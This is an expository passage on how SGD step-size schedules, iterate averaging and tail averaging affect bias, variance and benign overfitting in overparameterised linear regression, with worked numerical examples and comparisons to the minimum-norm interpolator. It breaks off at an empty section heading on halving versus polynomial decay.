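# How the learning-rate schedule of SGD shapes regularisation and generalisation in overparameterised linear regression

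## Linear regression by SGD: eigenvalues, step sizes and excess risk

Linear regression predicts a number from a list of features by taking a weighted sum of them. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) finds the weights by working through training examples one at a time, shifting the weights in the direction that reduces the squared error on the current example. The step size (learning rate) sets how far the weights shift, and the schedule is the sequence of step sizes over a run. Practitioners usually start with a large step size and reduce it later.

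A linear model with more weights than training examples is overparameterised. Many weight vectors then fit the training data exactly, but some predict new data well and others badly. Which one training produces depends on the algorithm's starting point, step sizes and stopping time. Statisticians call this effect implicit regularisation. Regularisation is anything that limits how much a model fits noise, and a penalty on large weights is an explicit form of it. The implicit effect is hard to calculate for neural networks, but for linear regression with squared error the calculation largely splits into a separate one for each direction in feature space.

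### The model

Each example consists of a feature vector x with d entries and a label y = ⟨w*, x⟩ + ε. Here w* is the weight vector of the best linear predictor, ⟨w*, x⟩ is the sum of the entries of x weighted by w*, and ε is noise, independent of x, with mean zero and variance σ². Theorists often let d be infinite, which extends the setting to kernel methods.

The matrix H = E[x xᵀ] measures how large the feature vector x is, on average, in each direction. Its eigenvectors v_1, v_2, … are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue λ_i is the average squared size of x along v_i, with λ_1 the largest. The eigenvalues together are called the spectrum, and their sum, the trace tr H, is the average squared length of x. The literature calls H the data covariance, though strictly it is a covariance only when the features have mean zero.

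Even w* makes errors, because of the noise. The excess risk of a weight vector w is its expected squared error on new data minus that of w*, and it works out as

R(w) = ‖w − w*‖²_H = Σ_i λ_i (v_i · (w − w*))².

An error therefore adds to the excess risk in proportion to the eigenvalue of the direction it lies in. An error of 1 adds 1 to the excess risk along a direction with eigenvalue 1, and 0.0001 along a direction with eigenvalue 0.0001. Many papers, including *Benign Overfitting of Constant-Stepsize SGD for Linear Regression* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2021), put a factor of ½ in front of the loss, which halves the excess risk and changes nothing else.

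At step t, SGD takes an example (x_t, y_t) and makes the update

w ← w + γ_t (y_t − ⟨w, x_t⟩) x_t,

where γ_t is the step size. One-pass SGD uses each example once, so the number of steps N is also the number of examples. Multi-pass SGD goes back over the same examples.

### Many exact fits and the one that SGD reaches

With n examples and d weights, fitting the data exactly means solving n equations in d unknowns. If d is larger than n, there are normally infinitely many solutions. For instance, if the only example is x = (1, 2) with y = 5, the weights (5, 0), (1, 2) and (−1, 3) all fit it, as does every other point on the line w_1 + 2w_2 = 5.

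SGD started at zero can reach only one of these solutions. Each update adds a multiple of the current feature vector, so after one step the weights are a multiple of x_1, after two steps a combination of x_1 and x_2, and so on. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives this induction, and *Fit without fear* (2021) gives the geometric version, that the whole optimisation path lies in the span of the training examples. In the small case, the span is the line through zero and (1, 2), which crosses the line of solutions only at (1, 2).

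That point, the exact fit inside the span, is also the minimum-norm interpolator, the shortest weight vector that fits every training example. Any exact fit is the sum of a part inside the span and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part doesn't change the predictions for the training examples, because its inner product with each of them is zero, and by Pythagoras it can only add length.

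If SGD starts somewhere other than zero, the part of the starting point perpendicular to the training examples never changes. Wu, Braverman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Direction Matters* that the run then ends at the exact fit closest to its start. In the small case, a run from (−2, 1), which is perpendicular to (1, 2), ends at (−1, 3). SGD converges only if the step sizes are not too large. *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) shows that a constant step size is small enough if it is at most 1/‖x_i‖² for every training example.

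On a fixed training set, every schedule that runs to convergence from zero ends at the same vector, regardless of the step sizes or their order. The schedule affects the result when SGD stops earlier, or when it uses each example only once and so does not fit them all. A schedule can also cause early stopping by itself. If the step size halves every hundred steps, the sum of all the step sizes is finite and SGD does not converge to that vector.

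### What a step does to each direction

Write e = w − w* for the error in the weights. Putting y = ⟨w*, x⟩ + ε into the update gives

e ← (I − γ_t x_t x_tᵀ) e + γ_t ε_t x_t.

In one-pass SGD the example x_t is new, so it is independent of the error e that the earlier examples left behind. Averaging over everything random then replaces x_t x_tᵀ by H and removes the noise term. The mean error obeys e ← (I − γ_t H) e, and its component along eigenvector v_i obeys

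mean error along v_i ← (1 − γ_t λ_i) × mean error along v_i.

Each direction shrinks at its own rate, without reference to the others. After N steps the share of the original error that survives along v_i is the product

(1 − γ_1 λ_i)(1 − γ_2 λ_i) ⋯ (1 − γ_N λ_i) ≈ exp(−λ_i T), where T = γ_1 + γ_2 + ⋯ + γ_N.

The approximation is good when each γ_t λ_i is small. T is the total step size of the run, and 1/T acts as a threshold on the eigenvalues. When λ_i is well above 1/T, SGD has learned the direction v_i, and almost none of the initial error along it remains. When λ_i is well below 1/T, SGD has barely reduced that error, so if the run started at zero, the weight along v_i is still close to zero.

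Suppose γ = 0.1 throughout and N = 1,000. Then T = 100 and the threshold is 0.01.

- For λ = 1 the surviving share is 0.9 to the power 1,000, about 10⁻⁴⁶, which is zero for any practical purpose.
- For λ = 0.01, right at the threshold, it is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or 0.37.
- For λ = 0.0001 it is 0.99.

Reducing the error in the last direction to 0.37 as well would take a total step size of 10,000, which means 100,000 steps at the same step size. The excess risk contains the squared error, so 0.37 at the threshold becomes 0.14.

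The factors in the product are plain numbers, so the order of the step sizes doesn't affect the mean error. A run with 500 steps at 0.15 and then 500 at 0.05 also has T = 100 and leaves 0.37 of the mean error at λ = 0.01, and swapping its two halves would leave exactly the same amount. Essentially only the total of the step sizes matters for the mean error, so any advantage of taking large steps first must come from the noise.

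Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, treat the reciprocal of the product of step size and number of steps as an effective regularisation strength. It plays the same role as the penalty strength in ridge regression, which adds a multiple of the squared length of the weight vector to the loss. A larger product corresponds to a weaker penalty, so SGD learns more of the signal but also fits more noise.

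### Bias error, variance error and the noise in each step

The excess risk includes both the mean error and the scatter of individual runs around the mean. Zou and colleagues split the error into two parts by imagining two runs on the same feature vectors. One starts at the real starting point and has labels without noise, and the other starts at w* and keeps the label noise. At every step, the errors of these two runs add up to the error of the real run.

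The bias error is the part of the excess risk due to signal not yet learned. Along v_i, it is λ_i times the squared surviving share times the squared initial error. The variance error is the rest of the excess risk, and most of it usually comes from label noise. Some comes from the random choice of examples and remains even when the labels are perfect, because a step on a single random x is a noisy version of a step on the average. Zou and colleagues count this sampling noise with the variance in their final risk bound.

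For Gaussian features the mean squared errors follow an exact rule. Bordelon and Mori (2026), in *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws*, state it for any schedule, and Valeyre (2026), in *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron*, derives it for a constant step size in a few lines. If c_i is the mean squared error along v_i and R = Σ_j λ_j c_j is the current excess risk, one step gives

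c_i ← (1 − γ_t λ_i)² c_i + γ_t² λ_i² c_i + γ_t² λ_i (R + σ²).

The first term is the shrinkage already derived, and the other two add new randomness. Through R, any error remaining in one direction adds a little to the squared error in every other direction. The directions are therefore no longer fully separate when we track squared errors, although they are coupled only through the single number R.

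Choosing a schedule involves a trade-off mostly because the shrinkage per step is proportional to γ_t, while the noise added is proportional to γ_t². Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps keeps T the same, so SGD learns the same amount of signal with about half the added noise. But this requires twice as many examples if each is used only once.

At a constant step size the two effects eventually balance. In Valeyre's formula for small steps, c_i settles at γσ²/2 in every direction, which is 0.05 when γ = 0.1 and σ² = 1. A direction with λ = 0.0001 is still far below that level after 1,000 steps, because each step adds only about 0.01 × 0.0001, which brings the noise there to roughly 0.001. SGD picks up little noise in weak directions for the same reason that it picks up little signal there. The effective dimension is the number of directions that do add noise to the solution.

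### How large a step size can be

The mean error decays to zero along every eigendirection if γ < 2/λ_1, because each factor 1 − γλ_i then lies between −1 and 1. Keeping the mean squared error bounded requires a smaller step size, often a much smaller one.

Colomban, Bach and Schaipp (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk of Learning-Rate Schedules for Least-Squares Regression with Discretely Distributed Features*, use a simplified model of the features that makes the reason easy to see. Each example points along one eigenvector of H, chosen with probability proportional to its eigenvalue, and has squared length tr H. A step multiplies the error along that eigenvector by 1 − γ tr H and leaves the other directions unchanged. Once γ exceeds 2/tr H, this factor is larger than 1 in absolute value, so each step increases the error along the eigenvector it acts on, even if the update averaged over examples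 would reduce it.

The step-size limit is a little lower for Gaussian feature vectors, because their lengths vary and the long ones are especially destabilising. Valeyre proves that this limit lies between 2/(tr H + 2λ_1) and 2/tr H. SGD is stable exactly when γ is below 1/λ_1 and the sum of γλ_i/(2 − 2γλ_i) over all directions is below 1. Signal-processing engineers have long known this condition from the adaptive filter of Widrow and Hoff, which uses the same update. In the machine-learning literature, Défossez and Bach (2014) had already tightened the bound on the allowed step size in *Constant Step Size Least-Mean-Square*. Many theorems assume a smaller step size than stability requires. For instance, Zou and colleagues assume γ below 1/(3 tr H) for Gaussian data.

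The trace's effect on the step-size limit depends on the spectrum. With 1,000 directions that all have eigenvalue 1, the limit is 2/1,002, about 0.002, whereas the mean error converges for any step size below 2. With eigenvalues λ_i = 1/i², the trace barely grows after the first few terms. The limit stays near 0.61 with 100 or more directions, so adding more weak features barely lowers it. Valeyre's analysis also implies that the noise level of a constant-step run grows without bound as γ approaches the limit, so a step size just below the limit is stable but too noisy to be useful unless the schedule reduces it later.

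For one-pass SGD, the limit also caps the total step size at about 2N/tr H, so the threshold 1/T cannot fall below about tr H/2N. Suppose the three eigenvalues from the earlier example, 1, 0.01 and 0.0001, were the whole spectrum of Gaussian data. A constant step size would have to stay below about 0.67. Even at that limit, 94 per cent of the initial mean error along the weakest direction would remain after 1,000 examples. Wu and colleagues call this the limited optimisation power of a single pass in *Risk Comparisons*.

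A common claim is that SGD learns large-eigenvalue directions first, so that a run stopped early has most of its remaining weight error along small-eigenvalue directions. *Direction Matters*, by Wu and colleagues, proves that for a fixed training set, under particular conditions, using a large initial step size and then a small one leaves the remaining error along large-eigenvalue directions.

### The common schedules

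A constant schedule keeps γ_t = γ_0 for the whole run. The last weight vector, called the last iterate, still has the full noise of that step size, so theorists usually return the averaged iterate instead. This is the mean of all the weight vectors from the run, or of only the later ones (tail averaging). The other schedules reduce the step size and return the last iterate.

*Last Iterate Risk Bounds of SGD with Decaying Stepsize* (2022) defines two of these schedules. The halving schedule, which Wu, Zou and colleagues call geometric decay, keeps the step size at γ_0 for a first phase and then halves it at regular intervals. With no separate first phase, the interval is about N/log₂N steps. The polynomial schedule divides γ_0 by t^p, where t is the number of steps since decay began and p is between 0 and 1.

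Linear decay lowers the step size in a straight line to zero over the run. It is the p = 1 case of γ_0(1 − t/N)^p, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call power decay in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*. Power decay is easy to confuse with polynomial decay, which depends on the number of steps taken and falls fastest at the very beginning. Power decay instead depends on the fraction of the run completed, so the user must fix N in advance, and the step size stays near γ_0 for a good part of the run.

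The constant-then-decay schedule holds the step size at γ_0 for most of the run, then lowers it over a final stretch. Language-model practitioners call it warmup-stable-decay (WSD) when it starts with a short warm-up. Colomban and colleagues use no warm-up and decay the step size linearly over the last fraction c of the steps.

The table works out what each schedule does to the mean error if it starts at γ_0 = 0.1 and runs for 1,000 steps.

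| Schedule | Step size at step t | Total step size T | Mean error left at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | 100 | 0.37 |
| Constant then decay, c = 0.2 | 0.1 up to step 800, then linear to zero | 90 | 0.41 |
| Linear | 0.1 × (1 − t/1,000) | 50 | 0.61 |
| Halving every 100 steps | 0.1, 0.05, 0.025, … | 20 | 0.82 |
| Polynomial, p = ½ | 0.1/√t | 6 | 0.94 |

The comparison is unfair to the schedules in the lower rows, since each could start from a larger step size and make up part of the difference. A fair comparison tunes γ_0 separately for each schedule. *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?* (2026) does this on a linear regression problem, the image task CIFAR-10 and the text task WikiText-103. The starting step size mattered far more than the schedule family, except that the constant schedule did worse on all three. On the linear regression problem, the best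 runs came very close to the edge of stability.

That fits the split between signal and noise. Li and colleagues describe the final risk, up to constant factors, as the sum of a signal term and a noise term. The signal term depends on the schedule only through T. In the noise term, each step adds γ_t², which later steps shrink. A constant schedule does well on the signal term, but too few steps remain at the end to shrink the noise from its last few steps.

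### Two exponents: how fast the spectrum falls and how hard the target is

To compare the rates of different schedules, theorists often assume that the eigenvalues follow a power law, λ_i = i^(−a). The spectrum exponent a is above 1 so that the trace stays finite as the number of directions grows. The trace is then at most a constant times λ_1, so stability limits of order 1/λ_1 and 1/tr H differ only by a constant factor.

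The source exponent r says how strongly the target w* is concentrated on the large-eigenvalue directions. For a pure power law, the signal in direction i, meaning what the excess risk would lose if SGD learned that direction perfectly, is

λ_i (v_i · w*)² = i^(−(1 + 2ar)).

A larger r puts more of the signal in the first few directions. The formal definition in *Risk Comparisons* requires ‖H^(−r) w*‖_H to be bounded. A pure power law with this exponent narrowly fails that condition, so the signal has to fall very slightly faster. Notation varies between papers. Li and colleagues write q for a and s for 2r, while Bordelon and Mori write b for the spectrum exponent and a for 1 + 2ar.

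When a = 2, the eigenvalues are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The signal falls as i^(−5) for an easy target with r = 1, but only as i^(−1.5) for a hard target with r = 1/8. A run with T = 100 has its threshold at 0.01, the eigenvalue of the tenth direction. The directions beyond the tenth contain 0.002 per cent of the easy target's signal and 24 per cent of the hard target's.

Longer runs reduce the bias error much faster for the easy target than for the hard one. The bias error falls as T^(−2r), because the threshold moves out to direction T^(1/a) and the signal beyond it shrinks at this rate. Halving the bias error takes about 1.4 times the total step size for the easy target and 16 times for the hard one.

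The border between easy and hard targets is at r = (a − 1)/(2a), which is 1/4 when a = 2. At the border, the squared coefficients (v_i · w*)² are the same in every direction. They shrink with i for easy targets and grow with i for hard ones. Bordelon and Mori find that for easy targets, the starting step size that best balances bias against noise falls as the run gets longer, and the stability limit stops mattering. For hard targets, they find that this step size would have to grow with the length of the run, which the stability limit prevents.

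## A constant step size with averaged iterates

Averaging the weight vectors removes much of the noise in the last iterate of a constant-step run. Zou and colleagues analyse the simplest version, which makes a single pass over N examples with step size γ and returns the mean of w_0, …, w_{N−1}. Their upper and lower bounds on its excess risk hold for any spectrum and agree up to constant factors.

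### What averaging does in each direction

Let δ_i = v_i · (w_0 − w*) be the initial error along v_i. After t steps the mean error there is (1 − γλ_i)^t δ_i. The average of these factors over the run is

(1 − (1 − γλ_i)^N) / (γλ_i N).

This is close to 1/(γλ_i N) if λ_i is well above 1/(γN), and close to 1 if λ_i is well below it. Zou and colleagues therefore split the directions at k*, the index of the last eigenvalue at least 1/(γN). The first k* directions are the head and the rest are the tail. The excess risk weights squared errors by λ_i, so the bias error is about δ_i²/(γ²N²λ_i) in a head direction and about λ_i δ_i² in a tail direction. SGD has therefore learned almost nothing in the tail directions.

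To see what the noise does, follow the effect of a single noisy label. At step t, the noise ε_t shifts the weight along v_i by γ ε_t (v_i · x_t). Each later step shrinks this shift by the factor 1 − γλ_i, so it lasts for about 1/(γλ_i) steps. In the head that is shorter than the run, and the shift contributes about

γ × 1/(γλ_i) × 1/N = 1/(λ_i N)

times ε_t (v_i · x_t) to the average. The step size has cancelled: a larger step makes a bigger shift that disappears sooner. Squaring the contribution, weighting it by λ_i and adding up all N examples gives σ²/N. Every head direction therefore adds about σ²/N to the excess risk, whatever its eigenvalue. Classical least squares has the same price, with a total of dσ²/N for d weights.

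In a tail direction, the shift has not died out by the end of the run, so it enters the average with a factor of at most γ. Summing over the steps as before gives a noise contribution of at most Nγ²λ_i²σ², which is (γNλ_i)² times that of a head direction. If λ_i is a tenth of the threshold 1/(γN), the direction adds at most a hundredth as much noise as a head direction.

Adding up the directions gives σ²D/N, where

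D = k* + γ²N² Σ_{i > k*} λ_i².

D is the effective dimension of the run, which depends on the step size and the number of examples as well as the spectrum. Zou and colleagues use "effective dimension" for k* alone, while Wu and colleagues and *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) use it for D.

Averaging greatly reduces the noise error along directions with large eigenvalues. With step size γ = 0.1 and noise variance σ² = 1, the noise error along a direction with eigenvalue 1 is about 0.05 for the last iterate and about 0.0001 for the average over 10,000 steps.

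### The upper and lower bounds

The full bounds contain one more source of error. Define

B = Σ_{i ≤ k*} δ_i²/(γ²N²λ_i) + Σ_{i > k*} λ_i δ_i²,

A = (1/(γN)) Σ_{i ≤ k*} δ_i² + Σ_{i > k*} λ_i δ_i².

Without the factor of ½ in the loss, the theorems of Zou and colleagues read

E[R(w̄)] ≤ 4B + 4 · (σ² + 2αA)/(1 − γα tr H) · D/N,

E[R(w̄)] ≥ B/50 + (σ²/25 + βA/500) · D/N.

Here w̄ is the averaged weight vector, and α and β are constants that describe the features. The upper bound holds for γ < 1/(α tr H), and the lower bound holds for γ < 1/λ_1 and N ≥ 500. Between the two bounds, the constants in front of B differ by a factor of 200, and those in front of the label noise differ by a factor of at least 100. The bounds therefore determine how the risk scales with γ, N and the spectrum, but only roughly determine its size.

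B is the bias error that gradient descent on the expected loss would have. The term with A is the sampling noise, which remains even with noiseless labels. Each x_t has components in many directions, so correcting an error in one direction disturbs the others. In a single step, these disturbances act like label noise whose variance is the current excess risk. Up to a small constant factor, A is the average excess risk over the run with noiseless labels, so a poor starting point makes the whole run noisier.

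The constants α and β come from assumptions on the fourth moments of the features. The upper bound requires that

E[x xᵀ M x xᵀ] ⪯ α tr(HM) H

for every symmetric matrix M without negative eigenvalues, where P ⪯ Q means that Q − P has no negative eigenvalues either. In effect, this limits how heavy the tails of the feature distribution can be in any direction. Gaussian features satisfy it with α = 3, and features with similarly light tails satisfy it with some other constant. The lower bound also requires that

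E[x xᵀ M x xᵀ] − HMH ⪰ β tr(HM) H,

which guarantees a minimum amount of sampling noise. For Gaussian features Zou and colleagues give β = 2. Zhao, Li and Gu (2026), in *Settling the Burn-in Gap*, give β = 1, with 2 only in one dimension. The correction changes a constant in the lower bound but no rate.

For the upper bound, the label noise only has to satisfy E[ε² x xᵀ] ⪯ σ²H. It can depend on the features, so the theorem also covers cases where the true relationship is not linear. The lower bound assumes that the noise is independent of the features.

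The theorem does not cover one simple case. If each feature vector points along a single randomly chosen eigenvector, as in the model of Colomban and colleagues, no constant α satisfies the theorem's assumption when the spectrum is infinite. Zou and colleagues conjecture that a modified proof would cover this case.

### A simpler proof

The original proof tracks the entire matrix E[(w_t − w*)(w_t − w*)ᵀ] with operators that act on matrices. In *A Simplified Analysis of SGD for Linear Regression with Weight Averaging*, Meterez, Morwani and colleagues (2025) recover bounds of the same form for Gaussian features with ordinary linear algebra. The excess risk depends only on the diagonal of this matrix in the basis of eigenvectors, whose entries are the mean squared errors c_i. For Gaussian features, the one-step rule in the previous section gives the next values of the c_i from their current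 values alone, so the proof can track these d numbers instead of all d² entries of the matrix.

The error of the averaged output involves products of errors at different times. Given the error at one step, the mean error k steps later is (I − γH)^k times that error, so these products reduce to the same diagonal entries.

The shorter proof shows more clearly where the factor 1/(1 − γα tr H) comes from. Noise raises the excess risk, which increases the sampling noise and so raises the excess risk further. Summing the contributions from this feedback shows that the noise part of c_i never exceeds γσ²/(1 − γα tr H).

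The method also extends easily to mini-batches, in which each step uses the average gradient of b examples. The label noise at each step falls by a factor of b, and α becomes 2/b, so the step size that the proof allows, 1/(λ_1 + α tr H), rises towards 1/λ_1 as the batch grows. Meterez and colleagues expect the method to work for other schedules too.

### A numerical example of the trade-off

If λ_i = 1/i², N = 10,000 and γ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.001, which lies between 1/31² and 1/32², so k* = 31. The head contributes 31/10,000 = 0.0031 to the variance factor D/N. The squared tail eigenvalues sum to about 0.0000107, and multiplying by Nγ² = 100 gives a tail contribution of about 0.0011. The variance factor is therefore about 0.0042, so the effective dimension D is about 42.

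With γ = 0.01, the threshold rises to 0.01 and k* falls to 10. The variance factor is then 0.0010 + 0.0003 = 0.0013, which corresponds to an effective dimension of 13. Cutting the step size tenfold reduces the variance factor only about threefold, because the factor is proportional to √(γ/N) for this spectrum.

For σ² = 1 and γ = 0.1, the theorems bound the label-noise error between 0.0002 and 0.033. A more direct calculation, which adds up the contributions of all the labels but ignores the feedback from sampling noise, gives 0.0021 for γ = 0.1 and 0.0006 for γ = 0.01. Each is about half the corresponding variance factor.

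The smaller step size leaves more of the signal unlearned. The table shows the effect on the easy and hard targets from the previous section, whose signals in direction i are i^(−5) and i^(−1.5) respectively. SGD starts at zero, and the bias is computed from the exact average of the shrinkage factors.

| Step size | Bias error, easy target | Bias error, hard target | Label-noise error |
|---|---|---|---|
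| 0.1 | 0.000004 | 0.33 | 0.0021 |
| 0.01 | 0.00028 | 0.60 | 0.0006 |

For the easy target, the smaller step size is better, with a total error of about 0.0009 against 0.0021. Its bias is 70 times larger but still smaller than the noise. For the hard target, the larger step size is clearly better, because nearly all the error is signal beyond the cutoff. An even larger step size would help, but for this spectrum the upper bound applies only to step sizes below about 0.2.

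Sampling noise doesn't change either conclusion. For the easy target, A is about 0.001 at the larger step size and 0.012 at the smaller one, which is negligible compared with σ² = 1. For the hard target, A is about 0.5 and 0.8, so the sampling noise is comparable to the label noise, but both kinds of noise are tiny compared with the bias.

### Which spectra allow the risk to vanish

If the starting point is a bounded distance from w*, the bias at a fixed step size falls at least as fast as 1/N, so the variance factor usually determines the rate. The variance factor goes to zero if k* grows more slowly than N and the squared tail eigenvalues sum to less than order 1/N. Zou and colleagues work out four examples.

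| Spectrum | Excess risk is at most of order |
|---|---|
| N^p eigenvalues of size N^(−p), and the other N^q − N^p of size 1/(N^q − N^p) | N^(p−1) + N^(1−q) |
| λ_i = i^(−a), with a > 1 | N^(−(a−1)/a) |
| λ_i = 1/(i log^b(i + 1)), with b > 1 | (log N)^(−b) |
| λ_i = e^(−i) | (log N)/N |

In the first example, the weak directions together have as much variance as the strong ones. The weak directions add little noise if they far outnumber the training examples, because each is then far below the threshold. The risk vanishes if p < 1 and q > 1. When the eigenvalues fall exponentially, the head stays very small, with only six directions for γ = 0.1 and N = 10,000.

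The third spectrum decays just fast enough to have a finite trace, and its guarantee improves very slowly. With b = 2, increasing N from 10,000 to 100 million examples reduces (log N)^(−b) by only a factor of four.

These rates don't apply to the hard target above, because the length of its weight vector grows without bound as the number of directions increases. The bias error for this target falls only as N^(−1/4).

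### Harmful and harmless fitting of noise

A model overfits when it fits the noise in its training labels. Overfitting is called benign when the model still predicts new data well. Zou and colleagues looked for benign overfitting in a simulation with Gaussian data, 2,000 features, noise variance 1 and target weights w*_i = 1/i. They ran constant-step SGD with iterate averaging on three spectra and took the mean of 20 runs. The best linear predictor has an expected squared error of 1, so a training error below 1 means that the model has fitted some of the noise.

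- With λ_i = 1/i, the training error fell below 1 and SGD predicted new data badly.
- With eigenvalues falling as 1/(i log² i), the training error was far below 1, but the excess risk on new data approached zero. This is benign overfitting.
- With λ_i = 1/i², the excess risk also approached zero, but SGD tended not to fit the training labels. Zhao and colleagues describe this as forgetting the noisy labels.

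The formula for D explains the first result. When λ_i = 1/i, the cutoff is at γN, so the head contributes γ to the variance factor and the tail adds about another γ. More examples don't reduce this total of roughly 2γ until the cutoff approaches the last of the 2,000 directions. When λ_i = 1/i², the variance factor keeps falling in proportion to √(γ/N).

The boundary between the first two spectra depends on whether the infinite sum of the eigenvalues converges. The simulation can illustrate this boundary but not test it, because with 2,000 directions every trace is finite.

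### Comparison with the minimum-norm interpolator

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, determined when the minimum-norm interpolator predicts well despite fitting all the label noise. Their cutoff k_0 is the smallest k for which

(λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + ⋯)/λ_{k+1} ≥ bN,

where b > 1 is a constant. The ratio on the left measures how many comparable weak directions remain after the first k. As long as k_0 is small compared with N, the variance error is, up to constants,

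σ² (k_0/N + N Σ_{i > k_0} λ_i² / (Σ_{i > k_0} λ_i)²).

The expression for SGD with a step size of order 1/tr H differs from the interpolator's in only two ways. Its cutoff depends on the size of each eigenvalue relative to tr H/N, and its denominator contains the square of the whole trace, while the interpolator's contains only the tail. If the tail eigenvalues have a small sum, the interpolator needs large weights to fit the noise exactly, and these make its predictions on new data worse. A single pass of SGD avoids this problem because it doesn't have to fit any label exactly.

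For eigenvalues λ_i = i^(−a) log^(−b)(i + 1), where b is now an exponent, Bartlett and colleagues prove that the interpolator's overfitting is benign only if a = 1 and b > 1, so the eigenvalues must fall just fast enough to have a finite sum. The excess risk of SGD vanishes in that case and also for every a > 1.

The difference can be large. For the spectrum λ_i = 1/i², the ratio in the interpolator's condition is roughly k + 1, so k_0 is at least about N. With 10,000 examples, the interpolator's cutoff is therefore at least about 10,000, while the cutoff for SGD with γ = 0.1 is 31. The interpolator's excess risk stays above a fixed fraction of σ² however large N is.

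The interpolator does better in a finite space whose dimension grows faster than N. Bartlett and colleagues consider eigenvalues that fall exponentially, and add a small constant to each. Overfitting is then benign if the sum of the added constants is small compared with N but not exponentially small. The noise can be spread over many equally weak directions, where it has little effect on predictions. For the first spectrum in the table of rates, with p < 1 and q > 1, the variance errors of the interpolator and SGD are of the same order.

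Zou and colleagues also compared the methods in simulations with 200 features. They created six problems by combining the spectra 1/i and 1/i² with target weights of 1, 1/i or i^(−10), and tuned each method's step size or penalty. SGD did far better than the interpolator on some of the problems and was comparable to ridge regression overall. Averaging only the iterates from the second half of the run worked better than averaging all of them.

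### Averaging only the later iterates

Full averaging retains some of the initial error even in directions that SGD learns quickly. With γ = 0.1 and λ = 1, the error of the last iterate shrinks by a tenth at each step and is negligible after 100 steps. But the average still includes the first few weight vectors, so after 10,000 steps its error is a thousandth of the initial error. In the head, the bias error of the average therefore falls only as 1/N², while that of the last iterate falls exponentially.

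Tail averaging discards the first s weight vectors, called the burn-in, and averages the remaining M = N − s. Jain and colleagues analysed it for least squares in *Parallelizing Stochastic Gradient Descent for Least Squares Regression* (2016). The mean error along v_i is already down to (1 − γλ_i)^s δ_i when averaging begins. Zhao and colleagues give the exact bias error, which without the factor of ½ is

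Σ_i δ_i² (1 − γλ_i)^(2s) (1 − (1 − γλ_i)^M)² / (γ²M²λ_i).

The factor (1 − γλ_i)^(2s) shrinks the leftover error in the strong directions exponentially fast. For eigenvalues far below the threshold, the factor is close to 1, so tail averaging doesn't help with signal that SGD has not had time to learn.

The drawback is more noise, because the average now contains fewer weight vectors. A head direction adds about σ²/M instead of σ²/N, so averaging only the second half roughly doubles the noise. In the example with γ = 0.01, tail averaging reduces the easy target's bias error from 0.00028 to 0.00002 but raises the label-noise error from 0.0006 to 0.0012. The total error increases unless the step size changes too. Full averaging has a total error of 0.00091 at its best step size, about 0.012, and tail averaging has 0.00087 at its best, about 0.0035. For the hard target, tail averaging with γ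 = 0.01 reduces the bias error from 0.60 to 0.52.

Tail averaging therefore improves the rate only if the head dominates the bias. Zhao and colleagues mention the case λ_i = δ_i² = i^(−2), where the bias error of full averaging falls only as N^(−3/2). Averaging only the second half of the iterates gives the same exponent, because most of the error lies in directions not yet learned. For power-law problems, the 1/N² limit of full averaging matters once the source exponent r is above 1. Tail averaging helps most in a finite-dimensional problem where every eigenvalue is well above the threshold, since the whole bias error then falls exponentially with s.

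Zou and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds for tail averaging that do not match. The upper bound includes sampling noise caused by the initial error in the head, but the lower bound does not. They conjectured that the upper bound was too high, and the simplified analysis by Meterez and colleagues did not settle the question. Zhao and colleagues have closed the gap under an extra condition, and found that both bounds were loose.

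The older upper bound was too high because most of the sampling noise that enters strong directions during the burn-in decays before averaging starts. The older lower bound was too low because some of the noise enters weak directions, where it barely shrinks and so remains in the average. Zhao and colleagues show this with two Gaussian features and perfect labels. The eigenvalues are 1 and 1/(4γM), the initial error has unit length and lies entirely along the strong direction, and the burn-in is as long as the averaging window. For γ = 0.1 and M = 500, their lower bound on the excess risk is about 8 × 10⁻⁸, while the older one is about 10⁻⁵¹. In practice, the effect of a small amount of label noise would outweigh even the larger number.

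The extra condition limits how much sampling noise can feed back on itself over the run. For power-law spectra, one sufficiently small constant step size satisfies it for runs of any length. For arbitrary spectra, Zhao and colleagues can guarantee the condition only with a step size that shrinks as one over the square root of the run length. For λ_i = 1/i² and 10,000 Gaussian examples, this general rule allows a step size of only about 0.002.

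Some condition of this kind is necessary. Zhao and colleagues construct two one-dimensional feature distributions with the same variance that both satisfy the moment assumptions with α = 3 and β = 1. During the burn-in, each step multiplies the squared error by 1 − 2γ + 2γ² for one distribution and by 1 − 2γ + 3γ² for the other. The ratio of their risks therefore grows exponentially with the length of the run, so no formula based only on the shared constants can be accurate for both.

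An exponential moving average is another way to reduce the influence of the initial weights. At each step it multiplies the old average by θ and adds 1 − θ times the current weights. *Understanding SGD with Exponential Moving Average* (Li and Gu, 2025) compares it with the other methods.

| Output | Bias in the strong directions | Label noise per direction, as a multiple of σ², up to constants |
|---|---|---|
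| Last iterate | falls exponentially in N | smaller of γλ_i and Nγ²λ_i² |
| Average of all N | falls as 1/N² | smaller of 1/N and Nγ²λ_i² |
| Average of the last M | falls exponentially in N − M | smallest of 1/M, γλ_i and Nγ²λ_i² |
| Moving average | falls exponentially in N | smallest of 1 − θ, γλ_i and Nγ²λ_i² |

The moving average matches the noise of tail averaging when (1 − θ)M = 1, but its bias decays exponentially only if θ stays fixed as the run gets longer. Matching an average over the second half of the run requires 1 − θ = 2/N, which leaves the starting point with a weight of about e⁻², or 14 per cent. A smaller θ reduces this weight but increases the noise.

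With the moving average, the user doesn't need to decide in advance when averaging should begin. *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) uses it instead of step-size decay for language models when the length of the run is unknown. If the length is known, a decaying step size can reduce the noise by a similar amount without averaging, because the last steps are small.

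## Halving the step size against polynomial decay

Practitioners usually keep only the last weight vector of a run. Without averaging, only the schedule can remove the noise that earlier steps left in the weights. Halving and polynomial decay both shrink the step size but leave very different amounts of noise in the directions with large eigenvalues.

### The label noise that a schedule leaves behind

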